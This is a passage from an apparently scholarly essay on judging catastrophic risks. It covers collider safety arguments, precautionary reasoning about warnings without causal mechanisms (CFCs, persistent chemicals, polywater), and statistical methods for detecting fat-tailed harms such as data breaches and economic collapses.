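For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date when the Earth formed. If disasters strike at random, the chance that a region survives for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters. If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which implies with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. Natural collisions would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10^(−12) a year.

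A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that we generally can't infer how often planets meet disaster from the Earth's formation date. This seems right for strangelets and black holes. Destroying one planet doesn't stop others from forming later, so the Earth's late formation is little evidence of how often such disasters happen. But vacuum decay would stop later planets from forming, and Tegmark and Bostrom need the argument most for that case.

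### How low does the limit have to be?

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asks whether these limits would be good enough even if they were all valid. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10^(−8) means 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The weakest useful limit from the Moon, 10^(−5), allows 60,000 expected deaths.

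Kent points out that an upper limit on the risk is not an estimate of it. The true risk may well be zero, and the limit partly reflects how many comparable collisions have occurred naturally. But anyone who offers such a limit alone as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were that high.

The physicists had been careless about this. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their upper limit, running it for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that even a limit as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". A later version dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

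Kent derives a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of an accident that kills around five people below one in a million a year. Scaling this limit to the whole population gives 10^(−15) a year, and also counting some 10^17 future lives lowers it to 10^(−22).

Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, which accepts any risk smaller than that of extinction by asteroid, about 10^(−9) a year. The limit from supernovae, 2 × 10^(−9) a year, narrowly fails even this standard. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that everyone dies of something.

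Another objection is that Kent counts the harms of an experiment but not its benefits. At $10 million per life, 120 expected deaths would cost $1.2 billion, and a collider might be worth more than that. Kent accepts that this argument could justify running RHIC, but says it would not justify calling the risk negligible. He also admits that physics research might have more than a 10^(−15) chance of leading to a discovery that saves a vast number of lives, or of doing some other great harm.

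That admission is a problem for his strictest standards, because at 10^(−22), unforeseeable effects matter far more than the risk under study. Kent makes a stronger case when he asks institutions to agree on acceptable limits before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we should not simply adopt a number like that. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

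P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

The second term is the risk that remains because the argument may be flawed. In their example, the reported risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The other rows of this table use different inputs.

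| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−9) | 10^(−3) | 10^(−3) | 10^(−6) |
| 10^(−40) | 10^(−3) | 10^(−3) | 10^(−6) |
| 10^(−40) | 10^(−3) | 10^(−12) | 10^(−15) |

Lowering the calculated risk from 10^(−9) to 10^(−40) makes almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the second term.

Ord and colleagues have good reasons not to set the chance of a flaw much lower. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each gives a total chance of error of about 0.3%. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*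 (2016) adds that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators of the time could not make black holes.

Suppose we accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance that the safety argument is flawed is 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the final word.

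This again raises the objection that the reasoning proves too much, since an argument that a new pasta shape is safe could also contain a mistake. With the same two 1-in-1,000 chances, the new shape would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, or 8,000 expected deaths. A million such novelties would make the end of the world more likely than not.

Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection about dropping a pencil. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so the risks of dropping it and of not dropping it cancel, like the imagined gods in Pascal's wager. Their reply works, though whether a warning must always name a mechanism is a separate question. It also shows that the formula settles very little by itself, because it requires a separate estimate of the chance of disaster given a flaw. For the pencil, that estimate comes from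 everything else we know about pencils.

With colliders too, the conclusion of a safety argument usually holds even when the argument is flawed. After Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect, their own calculation still gave a tiny risk, and when Wilczek's reasons failed, Giddings and Mangano found other reasons. This is only weak evidence, because the same selection effect applies to it, but it suggests that 0.15% is less bold than Ord and colleagues thought.

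Adding independent arguments also helps far more than refining one calculation. If three arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, with successive arguments based on evaporation, charge and dead stars. The true chance that all three fail is probably higher than one in a billion, because the arguments share some physics.

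### Would the fat-tail argument have stopped the colliders?

Colliders are a poor example of fat-tail arguments leading to absurd conclusions, because the observational record constrains their worst outcomes. Physicists found the relevant evidence by working out what each disaster would require and where else it would have left traces. The evidence differs by disaster, so the supernova rate limits the strangelet risk but not the risk of vacuum decay.

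In 1999, however, much of this work had not been done, and a strong precautionary principle might well have stopped RHIC. Taleb and colleagues demand near-certainty of safety. Jaffe and colleagues' concession about strangelets shows that observations alone could not provide it, though a regulator who also trusted nuclear theory could have approved the machine. A weaker principle that required only an investigation would have meant some months of work for a few physicists.

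The answers are also specific to each machine. For heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, with beam energy about 30 times higher, Dar and colleagues found that their safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 53,000. Their limit would then allow a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and they advised looking for better arguments. When physicists proposed a collider with seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov redid the black-hole analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), adding ways black holes could form in space that nobody had considered before.

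## Must a warning name a causal mechanism to deserve attention?

Physicists could check the fears about colliders because each named a causal mechanism. Nobody can check a warning that something terrible might happen if it doesn't say how. Under the mechanism test, we can dismiss such warnings, including the one about the new pasta shape, but we may also dismiss real dangers that nobody understands yet.

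### Mere possibilities

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) describes the mere possibility argument: A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we should not do A. Enthusiasts reverse this argument when they say we must develop nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of molecules, because it might clear blocked arteries. Anyone can make unlimited arguments of this kind, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in war.

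Hansson doesn't reject all such warnings. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen.

The pistol is a weaker counterexample to the mechanism test than it looks. Everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, so the only uncertainty is whether this one is loaded, and a person loses nothing by putting it down. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, gives a better example, a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil more efficiently and would eventually replace the common one. Suppose scientists have answered every specific worry about it, such as erosion and disease. He thinks it would still be reasonable to refuse to release it, because it might do harm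 that nobody has thought of. If he is right, a warning can deserve attention without naming a mechanism, but he then needs some other way to distinguish the earthworm from the pasta.

### Five steps for sorting warnings

His procedure has five steps. Suppose a government wants to spray a new mineral powder into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Critics say the powder might destroy ozone, slow crop growth, start a war, or do some harm nobody has foreseen.

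The first step is to look for possibilities that point the other way. Without the powder, warming might ruin harvests. The powder might even help crops, because it scatters sunlight and lets more of it reach the lower leaves. This step is meant to correct people's tendency to notice only the possibilities that suit their own side.

Chemists can then test the warning by putting the powder in a cold chamber with ozone and seeing whether the ozone breaks down faster. If it does, the warning is no longer a mere possibility, but otherwise it loses most of its force. Weitzman similarly used knowledge of natural selection to set aside the fear of engineered crops. Suppose the ozone doesn't break down faster.

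The third step consists of two symmetry tests. In the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. If nobody can tell whether the powder would slow crops or help them, those two possibilities cancel out. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. Countries might fight over bad weather that they blame on the powder, but they might also fight over droughts that the powder would have prevented. Unless we have a reason to think one of these wars is more likely, the fear of war doesn't favour either choice.

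Hansson argues that unforeseen effects need not cancel out either, even though they could be good or bad, because the options can differ in how much uncertainty they bring. Releasing the earthworm brings far more than leaving the soil alone. That isn't quite enough, because more uncertainty could also mean more pleasant surprises. But farms, cities and wild species have adapted to roughly the present atmosphere, so a large random change to it would probably do more harm than good. Sunstein might suspect that this assumes nature is benign, and on a warming planet, keeping the present climate may not be an option. The asymmetry is therefore weaker for the powder than for the earthworm, though it doesn't disappear.

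The fourth step is to judge how serious the remaining warnings are, based on whether the proposed action is new, whether its effects lack limits in space and time, and whether it interferes with a complex system. The powder is new to the stratosphere, unlike sulphur, which volcanoes have often put there. It would spread around the world, although most of it would fall out within a few years if the spraying stopped. It would also interfere with the climate, which is a very complex system. Hansson contrasts such a release with a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark, which involves nothing new. The possibility of unforeseen harm therefore deserves attention for the powder but not for the bridge or the pasta.

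In the last step, which Hansson (2007) explains in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, we imagine looking back on the decision from different futures and ask whether it was defensible given what we knew when we made it. A factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building that never burns has not made a mistake. For each option, we look for the future in which choosing it would be hardest to defend.

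| Option | Hardest future to defend it in |
|---|---|
| Spray at full scale now | The powder does damage that a small trial would have revealed |
| Ban all work on the powder | Warming causes famines that the powder could safely have prevented |
| Run a small trial and monitor it | Warming does serious harm during the extra years |

Ideally, one option would be acceptable in every future. If none is, we should choose the one whose worst case is least bad. Here that is probably the trial, because its critics could not say that the government had ignored a danger or discarded a remedy.

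This method resembles maximin, but it compares how wrong the decisions would have been rather than how bad the outcomes are. An owner who skipped expensive sprinklers can defend himself after a fire by pointing out that a fire was very unlikely. The method also works for extinction, even though nobody would be left to look back, because it relies on the values we have now. Its weakness is that two honest people can disagree about which decisions are defensible, and it gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

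None of the five steps requires a warning to name a mechanism. But naming one helps a warning pass them, because it gives scientists something to test and may give us a reason to think the harm is more likely than its opposite.

### Shue's three conditions

The philosopher Henry Shue gives mechanisms a larger role. Shue, in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, argues that we must act decisively, even without knowing the probability of a loss, when three conditions hold:

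- The possible loss is massive.
- The loss is likely enough to matter, because we understand the mechanism well and the conditions for it are accumulating.
- Prevention does not cost too much, considering both the size of the loss and the other uses for the money.

The second condition, which Shue (2015) calls the "anti-paranoia requirement" in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, stops us from reacting to every imaginable threat. It would be a disaster if all the oxygen on Earth burst into flame, but we know of no mechanism that could cause this. Climate change meets the condition because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure the gases building up. Shue also stresses that an unknown probability need not be small.

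Probability matters more in this argument than Shue suggests. He wants us to keep reducing the risk until further reductions cost too much. To tell when that happens, we need at least a rough idea of how much risk each measure removes. Spending $100 billion may be sensible if it halves a risk, but not if it reduces the risk by only a thousandth.

Shue also means his conditions to be sufficient for action, not necessary, so he doesn't claim that we can ignore a danger that fails to meet them. Someone who dismisses every warning without a mechanism therefore can't cite him for support. Hansson's procedure helps decide which warnings to consider, while Shue's conditions identify those that already justify large and costly measures. The powder's unforeseen harms pass Hansson's procedure but don't meet Shue's conditions, since nobody has described how they would happen. They are therefore a good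 reason to run a trial before full-scale spraying, but not to ban spraying permanently.

Shue's conditions can be met too late, even when they are used as a trigger for large measures. In his earlier chapter, he set aside the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which the United Nations climate panel then considered unlikely this century. In 2015 he reported 2014 research that found the collapse was already under way and irreversible, though it would probably take another 200 to 300 years. If so, the last chance to prevent it had passed before most people realised what was happening. Shue concludes that we should act promptly once his conditions hold, but the example is also a reason to take some precautions before they do.

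### What the test would have missed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, are the best example of a danger that people would have missed by requiring every warning to name a causal mechanism. According to *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (Cousins, Ng and colleagues, 2019), production began in the late 1930s. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had measured the gases in the atmosphere, concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

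A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described one. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. After a chlorine atom destroys one ozone molecule, further reactions free it to destroy another, so a single atom can destroy a great many.

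A regulator who demanded a mechanism would have approved CFCs every year for more than three decades. But requiring a mechanism explains only part of the delay, because governments didn't sign the Montreal Protocol until 1987, 13 years after the mechanism was known, and at first agreed only to reduce some of the emissions. The gases last so long that the ozone layer needs decades to recover even after a phase-out.

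Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, quotes three writers who imagine that a new chemical might start a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer and all life. They think it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis because of this possibility. They are right about the ban, but CFCs did damage the ozone layer through a chain reaction. How strange a story sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true. CFCs differed from an arbitrary new chemical in 1973 because factories were making them in huge quantities and the gases were staying in the air.

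### Persistence as half a mechanism

Explaining how a chemical causes harm means explaining how it reaches a high concentration and what it does there. Scientists knew a good deal about how CFCs build up before anyone knew what they did once they had built up. Cousins and colleagues argue that knowing a chemical will build up can be enough to justify regulating it if it is highly persistent, meaning that it breaks down very slowly. They suggest a half-life of more than six months as a rough guide.

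They use a simple model of the world's air, soil and surface water to show why. Two imaginary chemicals each enter the air at a constant 100 moles an hour and differ only in how quickly they break down.

| | Half-life of 2 days | Half-life of 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the amount levels off | 20 days | 33 years |
| Amount present by then | 6,900 moles | 4.1 million moles |

The amount levels off when losses equal releases. If releases then stop, less than 1% of the short-lived chemical remains after two weeks, but the persistent one takes years to fall by half. In another run of the model, releases of a persistent chemical rise for ten years and then decline for ten, but its concentration in soil keeps rising for more than four years after releases peak. If a short-lived chemical turns out to be harmful, regulators can correct the mistake quickly, so it is safer for them to wait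 for a mechanism before acting.

A chemical with an unknown effect can threaten the whole planet only if it spreads widely and disrupts something that life depends on. *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution* (Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2013) argues that there is no single safe limit for chemical pollution, because different chemicals can cross different planetary limits. *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats* (MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2014) describes profiles that dangerous chemicals might fit, based on their effects and on how the environment is exposed to them. The hardest part is ranking chemicals by effects that nobody knows about, so the 2014 paper recommends ranking them by exposure while monitoring the Earth's vital processes for unexplained disruption. Regulators can do this before anyone knows the full causal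 mechanism.

Persistence is far from a perfect warning sign. Trifluoroacetic acid, for example, is highly persistent, but its known toxicity as of 2019 was relatively low. Cousins and colleagues say it is very likely that additional persistent chemicals will prove harmful, because many of the known ones have. But their main examples are well known because they caused harm. To estimate how often persistence leads to harm, we would also need to count the persistent chemicals that have done none. The review of false alarms had the same weakness.

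Cousins and colleagues would first phase out non-essential uses of persistent chemicals. Where a chemical is essential and has no substitute, they would allow it but try to prevent emissions. Under this rule, a plastic softener that is slightly cheaper than the alternatives would be phased out, and little would be lost if it turned out to be harmless. A persistent chemical in a life-saving medical device could stay.

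In 2019, apparently no jurisdiction regulated chemicals for persistence alone. *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management* (2020) applied the argument for doing so to PFAS, thousands of very stable fluorine compounds found in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. In January 2023, five European countries proposed restricting PFAS as a class across the European Union, mainly because they are so persistent. The EU's chemicals agency was still evaluating the proposal at the start of 2026. In 2023 the EU also created a hazard class for substances that are very persistent and very mobile in water. Companies have had to apply it to new substances since May 2025. A substance can fall into this class without evidence that it is toxic, although persistence alone is still not enough.

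### Stories with mechanisms

The mechanism test also lets through warnings that deserve little attention. In 1969 *Nature* published a letter about polywater, a new form of water that some chemists believed they had made. The letter warned that polywater might turn all ordinary water on Earth into polywater and so destroy all life. The warning named a clear mechanism, but polywater did not exist. Hansson points out that if scientists had heeded the warning and stopped experimenting, they might never have discovered this.

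Warnings about strangelets also described a step-by-step path to disaster, as do warnings about self-replicating nanomachines. Suppose a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram makes a copy of itself every hour from whatever is around it, and each copy does the same. If nothing stopped them, the machines would outweigh the Earth in about five and a half days. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has shown that such a machine is possible, or that it could find enough energy and the right materials to keep copying itself.

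Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely, because every added step also has to be true. If a disaster requires five independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. A mechanism is therefore good evidence only if we have support for each step, it makes predictions that could fail, and we know that the conditions it depends on are present.

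| Warning | Support for each step | Predictions that could fail | Conditions present |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1974 | Yes, from chemistry and measurements of the air | Chlorine compounds should appear in the stratosphere, and they did | Yes |
| Strangelets, 1999 | For some steps only | The Moon or the stars should show damage, and they don't | Not known |
| Polywater, 1969 | No | Careful experiments should confirm that it exists, and they didn't | No |
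| Nanomachines | Bacteria show that copying is possible, but not that anything could consume the Earth | Few so far | No |

Predictions are useful even when they fail, because the failures let us stop worrying. If a warning makes no predictions about what will happen before the disaster itself, we have nothing to check that could support or refute it.

Requiring a causal mechanism is too strict a test for deciding which warnings to investigate, because lists of mechanisms are rarely complete. In *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, Hansson (2016) warns against any decision rule that excludes a whole type of information in advance. He also cites an influential 1975 study that predicted one case of core damage in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. Ten such accidents occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in every 1,500, 13 times the predicted rate. Engineers can understand many paths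 to an accident and still miss others, or fail to see that one fault could disable two safety systems at once.

Good evidence of harm can also come without a mechanism. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, long before anyone could explain in detail how smoke causes tumours. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism has neither kind of support. Large studies found no link, and Hansson notes that nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. The studies are the stronger evidence against the claim, because an unknown mechanism could still exist. No such comparison is possible for extinction, so the case for a warning must depend much more on a supported mechanism.

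Even a poorly supported warning can justify a short pause. In July 1974, biologists voluntarily postponed some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because they feared it might be dangerous. They resumed the work with safeguards after scientists at a conference in February 1975 agreed that the dangers were manageable. Learning this was worth delaying the experiments for seven months.

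But temporary precautions can be hard to end, as with food irradiation. Hansson says that 44 years later, some activists still described genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever donating blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Some kept the lifetime ban long after better blood tests had made a much shorter waiting period sufficient. A government that takes precautions because of a warning with little support should decide at the start which findings would end them.

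## How can one tell whether a harm is fat-tailed?

A well-supported mechanism shows that a harm can happen, but not how large it can get. A kitchen fire and a fire that destroys a city can start in the same way. The fat-tail test therefore requires evidence about size, particularly about how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger.

### The harm and the forecast

People who say that a risk has a fat tail may mean that the harm itself is fat-tailed, or only that their forecast of it is. Suppose a ferry company wants to know how heavy a full load of passengers can get. The total weight of several hundred unrelated people closely follows a normal distribution, so extreme loads are very rare. But after only five crossings, the company has little idea how much loads vary. As in Weitzman's theorem, it has to allow for this uncertainty, which makes its forecast a fat-tailed Student-t distribution.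 Under that forecast, the next load has about a 1 in 370 chance of exceeding the average by more than six times the measured standard deviation. After 3,650 crossings, the distribution of loads is the same, but the company knows it much better, and the forecast chance falls to about 1 in a billion.

If a loss follows a power law, more records make us more certain of its exponent, but the forecast still has a fat tail. Data on a harm can therefore support only the claim that the harm itself is fat-tailed.

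### What makes a tail fat

When there are few records, the best evidence is often the process that produces the harm. One process that makes fat tails is multiplicative growth, in which each increase is proportional to the size already reached. Suppose a forest fire doubles in size every hour, and firefighters have the same chance of putting it out each hour. The chance that the fire is still burning falls by a fixed fraction with each doubling, so the final sizes of such fires follow a power law.

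| Chance of putting the fire out each hour | Tail exponent | Chance that it grows about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | 6% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 75% | 2 | 1 in a million |

If growth instead continues for a fixed time, with many random percentage gains and losses, the result is close to a lognormal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the size is normal. Its extremes become rarer more slowly than exponentially, so its tail is fat, but they eventually become rarer faster than under any power law. (Conte and Kelly (2021) reserve the word "fat" for power-law tails and call the lognormal "heavy-tailed".)

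Cascades through connected parts can also make a tail fat. When one power line fails, its neighbours have to carry its load, and some of them may fail too. The size of a blackout then depends less on the first fault than on how close the other lines were to their limits.

Independence makes the tail thinner. If 10,000 scattered houses each have a 1% chance of burning down in a year, about 100 will burn, and the chance that 200 or more do is less than one in a billion billion. If the same houses stand side by side in a wooden town, one spark could burn them all. Barriers such as firebreaks restore some independence, and physical limits end the tail, since a fire can't burn more forest than there is.

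### Machines, money and deaths

A harm can have a fat tail when we measure it in one way but not in another. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach, which makes the average infinite if nothing limits the size of a breach. But large breaches cost less per record. If cost rises as the number of records to the power of *b*, where *b* is less than 1, the tail exponent for cost is 0.7/*b*, which means a thinner tail.

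*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) reports two estimates of *b* by other researchers, 0.76 for moderate breaches and 0.3 for a sample that included much larger ones. The first estimate gives an exponent of 0.9 for cost, so the average cost is still infinite. The second gives 2.3, so the average is finite and extreme breaches contribute little to it. When harm grows faster than size, the same formula gives a lower exponent for harm than for size. If the damage from a flood rises with the square of its depth, an exponent of 2 for depth becomes 1 for damage.

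A fat tail in the number of machines a computer virus infects need not mean a fat tail in deaths. If the virus infects only office computers, people lose work but probably nobody dies. If one machine in 10,000 keeps a patient alive, deaths will have the same tail exponent as infections, but only up to the number of patients who depend on such machines.

Nordhaus found a similar gap between deaths and economic losses among 25 of the deadliest natural disasters between 1950 and 2007. Only one, in Iran, coincided with one of the largest economic disasters, and he attributes that economic decline to the revolution and the oil market. The 1976 earthquake in China killed 242,000 people, but the country's output grew by more than half over the next ten years.

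### Fitting a power law

If there are enough records, we can estimate the tail directly. Many researchers used to plot the data on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) show that this method is unreliable and propose a better one.

The first step is to choose a threshold, because a power law usually describes only the larger events. They pick the threshold above which the data lie closest to a fitted power law. If *n* losses exceed the threshold *m*, the estimated tail exponent is *n* divided by the sum of ln(*x*/*m*) over those losses. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the losses above it are 12, 20, 50 and 200. The logarithms add up to 5.5, so the exponent is 4/5.5, or 0.73. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of *n*, which here is 0.36. (Clauset and colleagues use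 a different exponent, α, which is the tail exponent plus 1.)

This formula gives an answer even for data that don't follow a power law. So Clauset and colleagues next generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measure how much each one differs from its own best fit. If no more than 10% of the artificial data sets differ from their fits by more than the real data differ from theirs, they reject the power law. Otherwise they treat it as plausible and compare it with alternatives such as the lognormal by calculating which makes the data more likely.

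They applied the method to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. They rejected a power law for seven, including earthquakes and forest fires. Only one data set, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, strongly supported a power law over all the alternatives. They could rule out the lognormal for only one data set. For US blackouts, they had 59 events above the threshold and could not confidently rule out even a thin-tailed exponential.

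Battle deaths in wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as a share of the population of the countries involved, had an estimated tail exponent of 0.7 (standard error 0.2), but a lognormal distribution was also plausible.

When two curves both fit the data, the choice between them doesn't matter within the range of the data, but it does far beyond it. The table compares a power law with a lognormal that matches it at losses of 10 and 100.

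| Chance of a loss greater than | Power law, exponent 1 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 26 billion |

A hundred records, nearly all of them below 100, would not be enough to tell these curves apart, even though a loss of a million is 26,000 times more likely under the power law.

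### Why a short record misleads

The problem is worst when the exponent is close to 1. Suppose losses start at 1 and follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1. The average loss is 11, but half of that average comes from losses above 1,000, and only 1 loss in 2,000 is that large. An insurer with a hundred records has a 95% chance of never having seen one. If it hasn't, the expected average of its records is about 5.5, so premiums based on them would cover only half of what it will eventually have to pay.

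The insurer also can't be sure of the exponent. If it estimates an exponent of 1 from a hundred losses, the standard error is 0.1, so the true value could easily be 0.8 or 1.2. The average loss is 6 if the exponent is 1.2, but infinite if it is 0.8, unless something limits the size of losses.

Real records can mislead in the same way. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, the earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 was six times larger than the most powerful one previously measured there.

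### Collapses in national output

Nordhaus used this kind of analysis to test whether economic collapses have a tail fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply. In his 2010 draft, he measured the change in output per person over every ten-year window from 1950 to 2007 in 188 countries. This gave him 6,543 windows, many of them overlapping. Output fell by at least about 15% in 11% of the windows, and by more than half in 1.1%.

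The expected value of an extra dollar is infinite unless the tail exponent is above people's risk aversion, η. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a share *c* of its earlier level is *c*^*a*, which is a power law in 1/*c* with a tail exponent of *a*. The probability density is then proportional to *c*^(*a*−1). The value of an extra dollar grows as *c*^(−η), so its expected value is proportional to the integral of *c*^(*a*−1−η), which is finite near zero only if *a* is greater than η. Expected utility is finite under the weaker condition that *a* is greater than η−1.

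Nordhaus's draft mixes up two exponents. In his theory, *k* is the exponent of the density, *a*−1, but he then inserts the slope he measured in the data, which is *a*. As a result, he writes that with an exponent of 3, the expected value of an extra dollar becomes infinite only if risk aversion is at least 4, when the correct threshold is 3.

| Sample | Tail exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
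| All declines of at least about 15% | 4.22 | 0.16 |
| Declines of more than 70% | 2.36 | 0.75 |

His conclusion still holds for the full sample after the correction. With an exponent of 4.22, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite even if risk aversion is 4, which is higher than most economists assume. For the worst declines, the exponent is 2.36, so the expected value is finite if risk aversion is 2 but infinite if it is 3. The range within two standard errors of that estimate is about 0.9 to 3.9, so the expected value could be infinite even at a risk aversion of 2.

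That second estimate also depends on very little data. Its standard error of 0.75 implies only about ten windows, and Nordhaus notes that the most extreme ones all come from Liberia, where output per person fell by 89% between 1984 and 1994. Because the windows overlap, they count much of the same collapse several times, and he warns that the true errors are larger than reported. The exponent of 4.22 correctly predicts how often output falls by more than half, but it predicts only about 0.1 windows as bad as Liberia's worst. With data from only one country, we can't tell whether Liberia was unlucky or something different happens in the very worst collapses.

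These data are good evidence about wars, revolutions and oil shocks in single countries, but much weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because Liberia collapsed while most of the world could still trade with it and send aid. A collapse with a new cause could also have a different tail.

### Data breaches and cyberattacks

Studies of cyber losses have far more events to work with, but they still disagree about the tail. Maillart and Sornette analyzed 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008 and found that a power law with an exponent of 0.7 (standard error 0.1) fitted well above about 70,000 records. The exponent was the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and hospitals. With an exponent this low, the few largest breaches dominate the total, so doubling the number of years would typically multiply the number of lost records by about 2.7, even if breaches became no more frequent.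 People might then mistake the effect of a longer observation period for worsening security.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches, and only the lognormal fitted. They suggest this is because companies grow multiplicatively and breaches grow along with the companies' databases. Their result partly conflicts with Maillart and Sornette's, but Maillart and Sornette fitted only large breaches, while Edwards and colleagues fitted breaches of every size, most of them small. The largest breaches departed from the lognormal curve. The fit to the largest breaches matters more for judging extremes, although there are fewer of them to test it with.

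The largest breach in Edwards and colleagues' data, which ended in 2015, exposed 130 million records. Wheatley and colleagues' data, which ended in 2017, included a breach of 3 billion records, more than a fifth of the total in their set. They found that a lognormal and a power law with an upper limit fitted hacking breaches about equally well. They also found that hacking breaches were becoming larger and more frequent, whereas Edwards and colleagues had found no trend in size or frequency.

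Insurers worry more about cyber events that hit many companies at once, such as the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024, than about a breach at one company, which is rarely a catastrophe. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for such events and found more than 150. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The data were plausibly consistent with a power law with a tail exponent of 0.74, under which events ten times larger are about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off fitted slightly better, but the differences were too small to choose between the distributions.

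The largest event in Henderson and colleagues' data is MOVEit, a 2023 attack through file-transfer software. Extrapolating from it, they estimate that an event 100 times larger, costing about $200 billion, would happen once every 206 years on average. They find this reassuring because insurers have coped with natural disasters of that size. But the standard deviation of the estimate is 621 years, three times the estimate. They also assume that losses rise in proportion to victims, though CrowdStrike had fewer victims than MOVEit in their data but cost more.

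The exponent is a bigger problem for their conclusion. Because it is below 1, each tenfold range of event sizes adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the range below it. Suppose a MOVEit-sized event costs $2 billion and happens every 4.2 years, as they estimate. The expected loss is then about $3 billion a year if no event can cost more than $200 billion, and about $14 billion a year if the limit is $20 trillion. Whether insurers can afford the risk depends heavily on that limit, and five years of claims include no event close to that size.

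### Do large systems have cut-offs?

A tail that is fat over the range of the data may still end before it reaches catastrophic harms. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better than one without for nine of their 24 data sets, including earthquakes, solar flares and forest fires.

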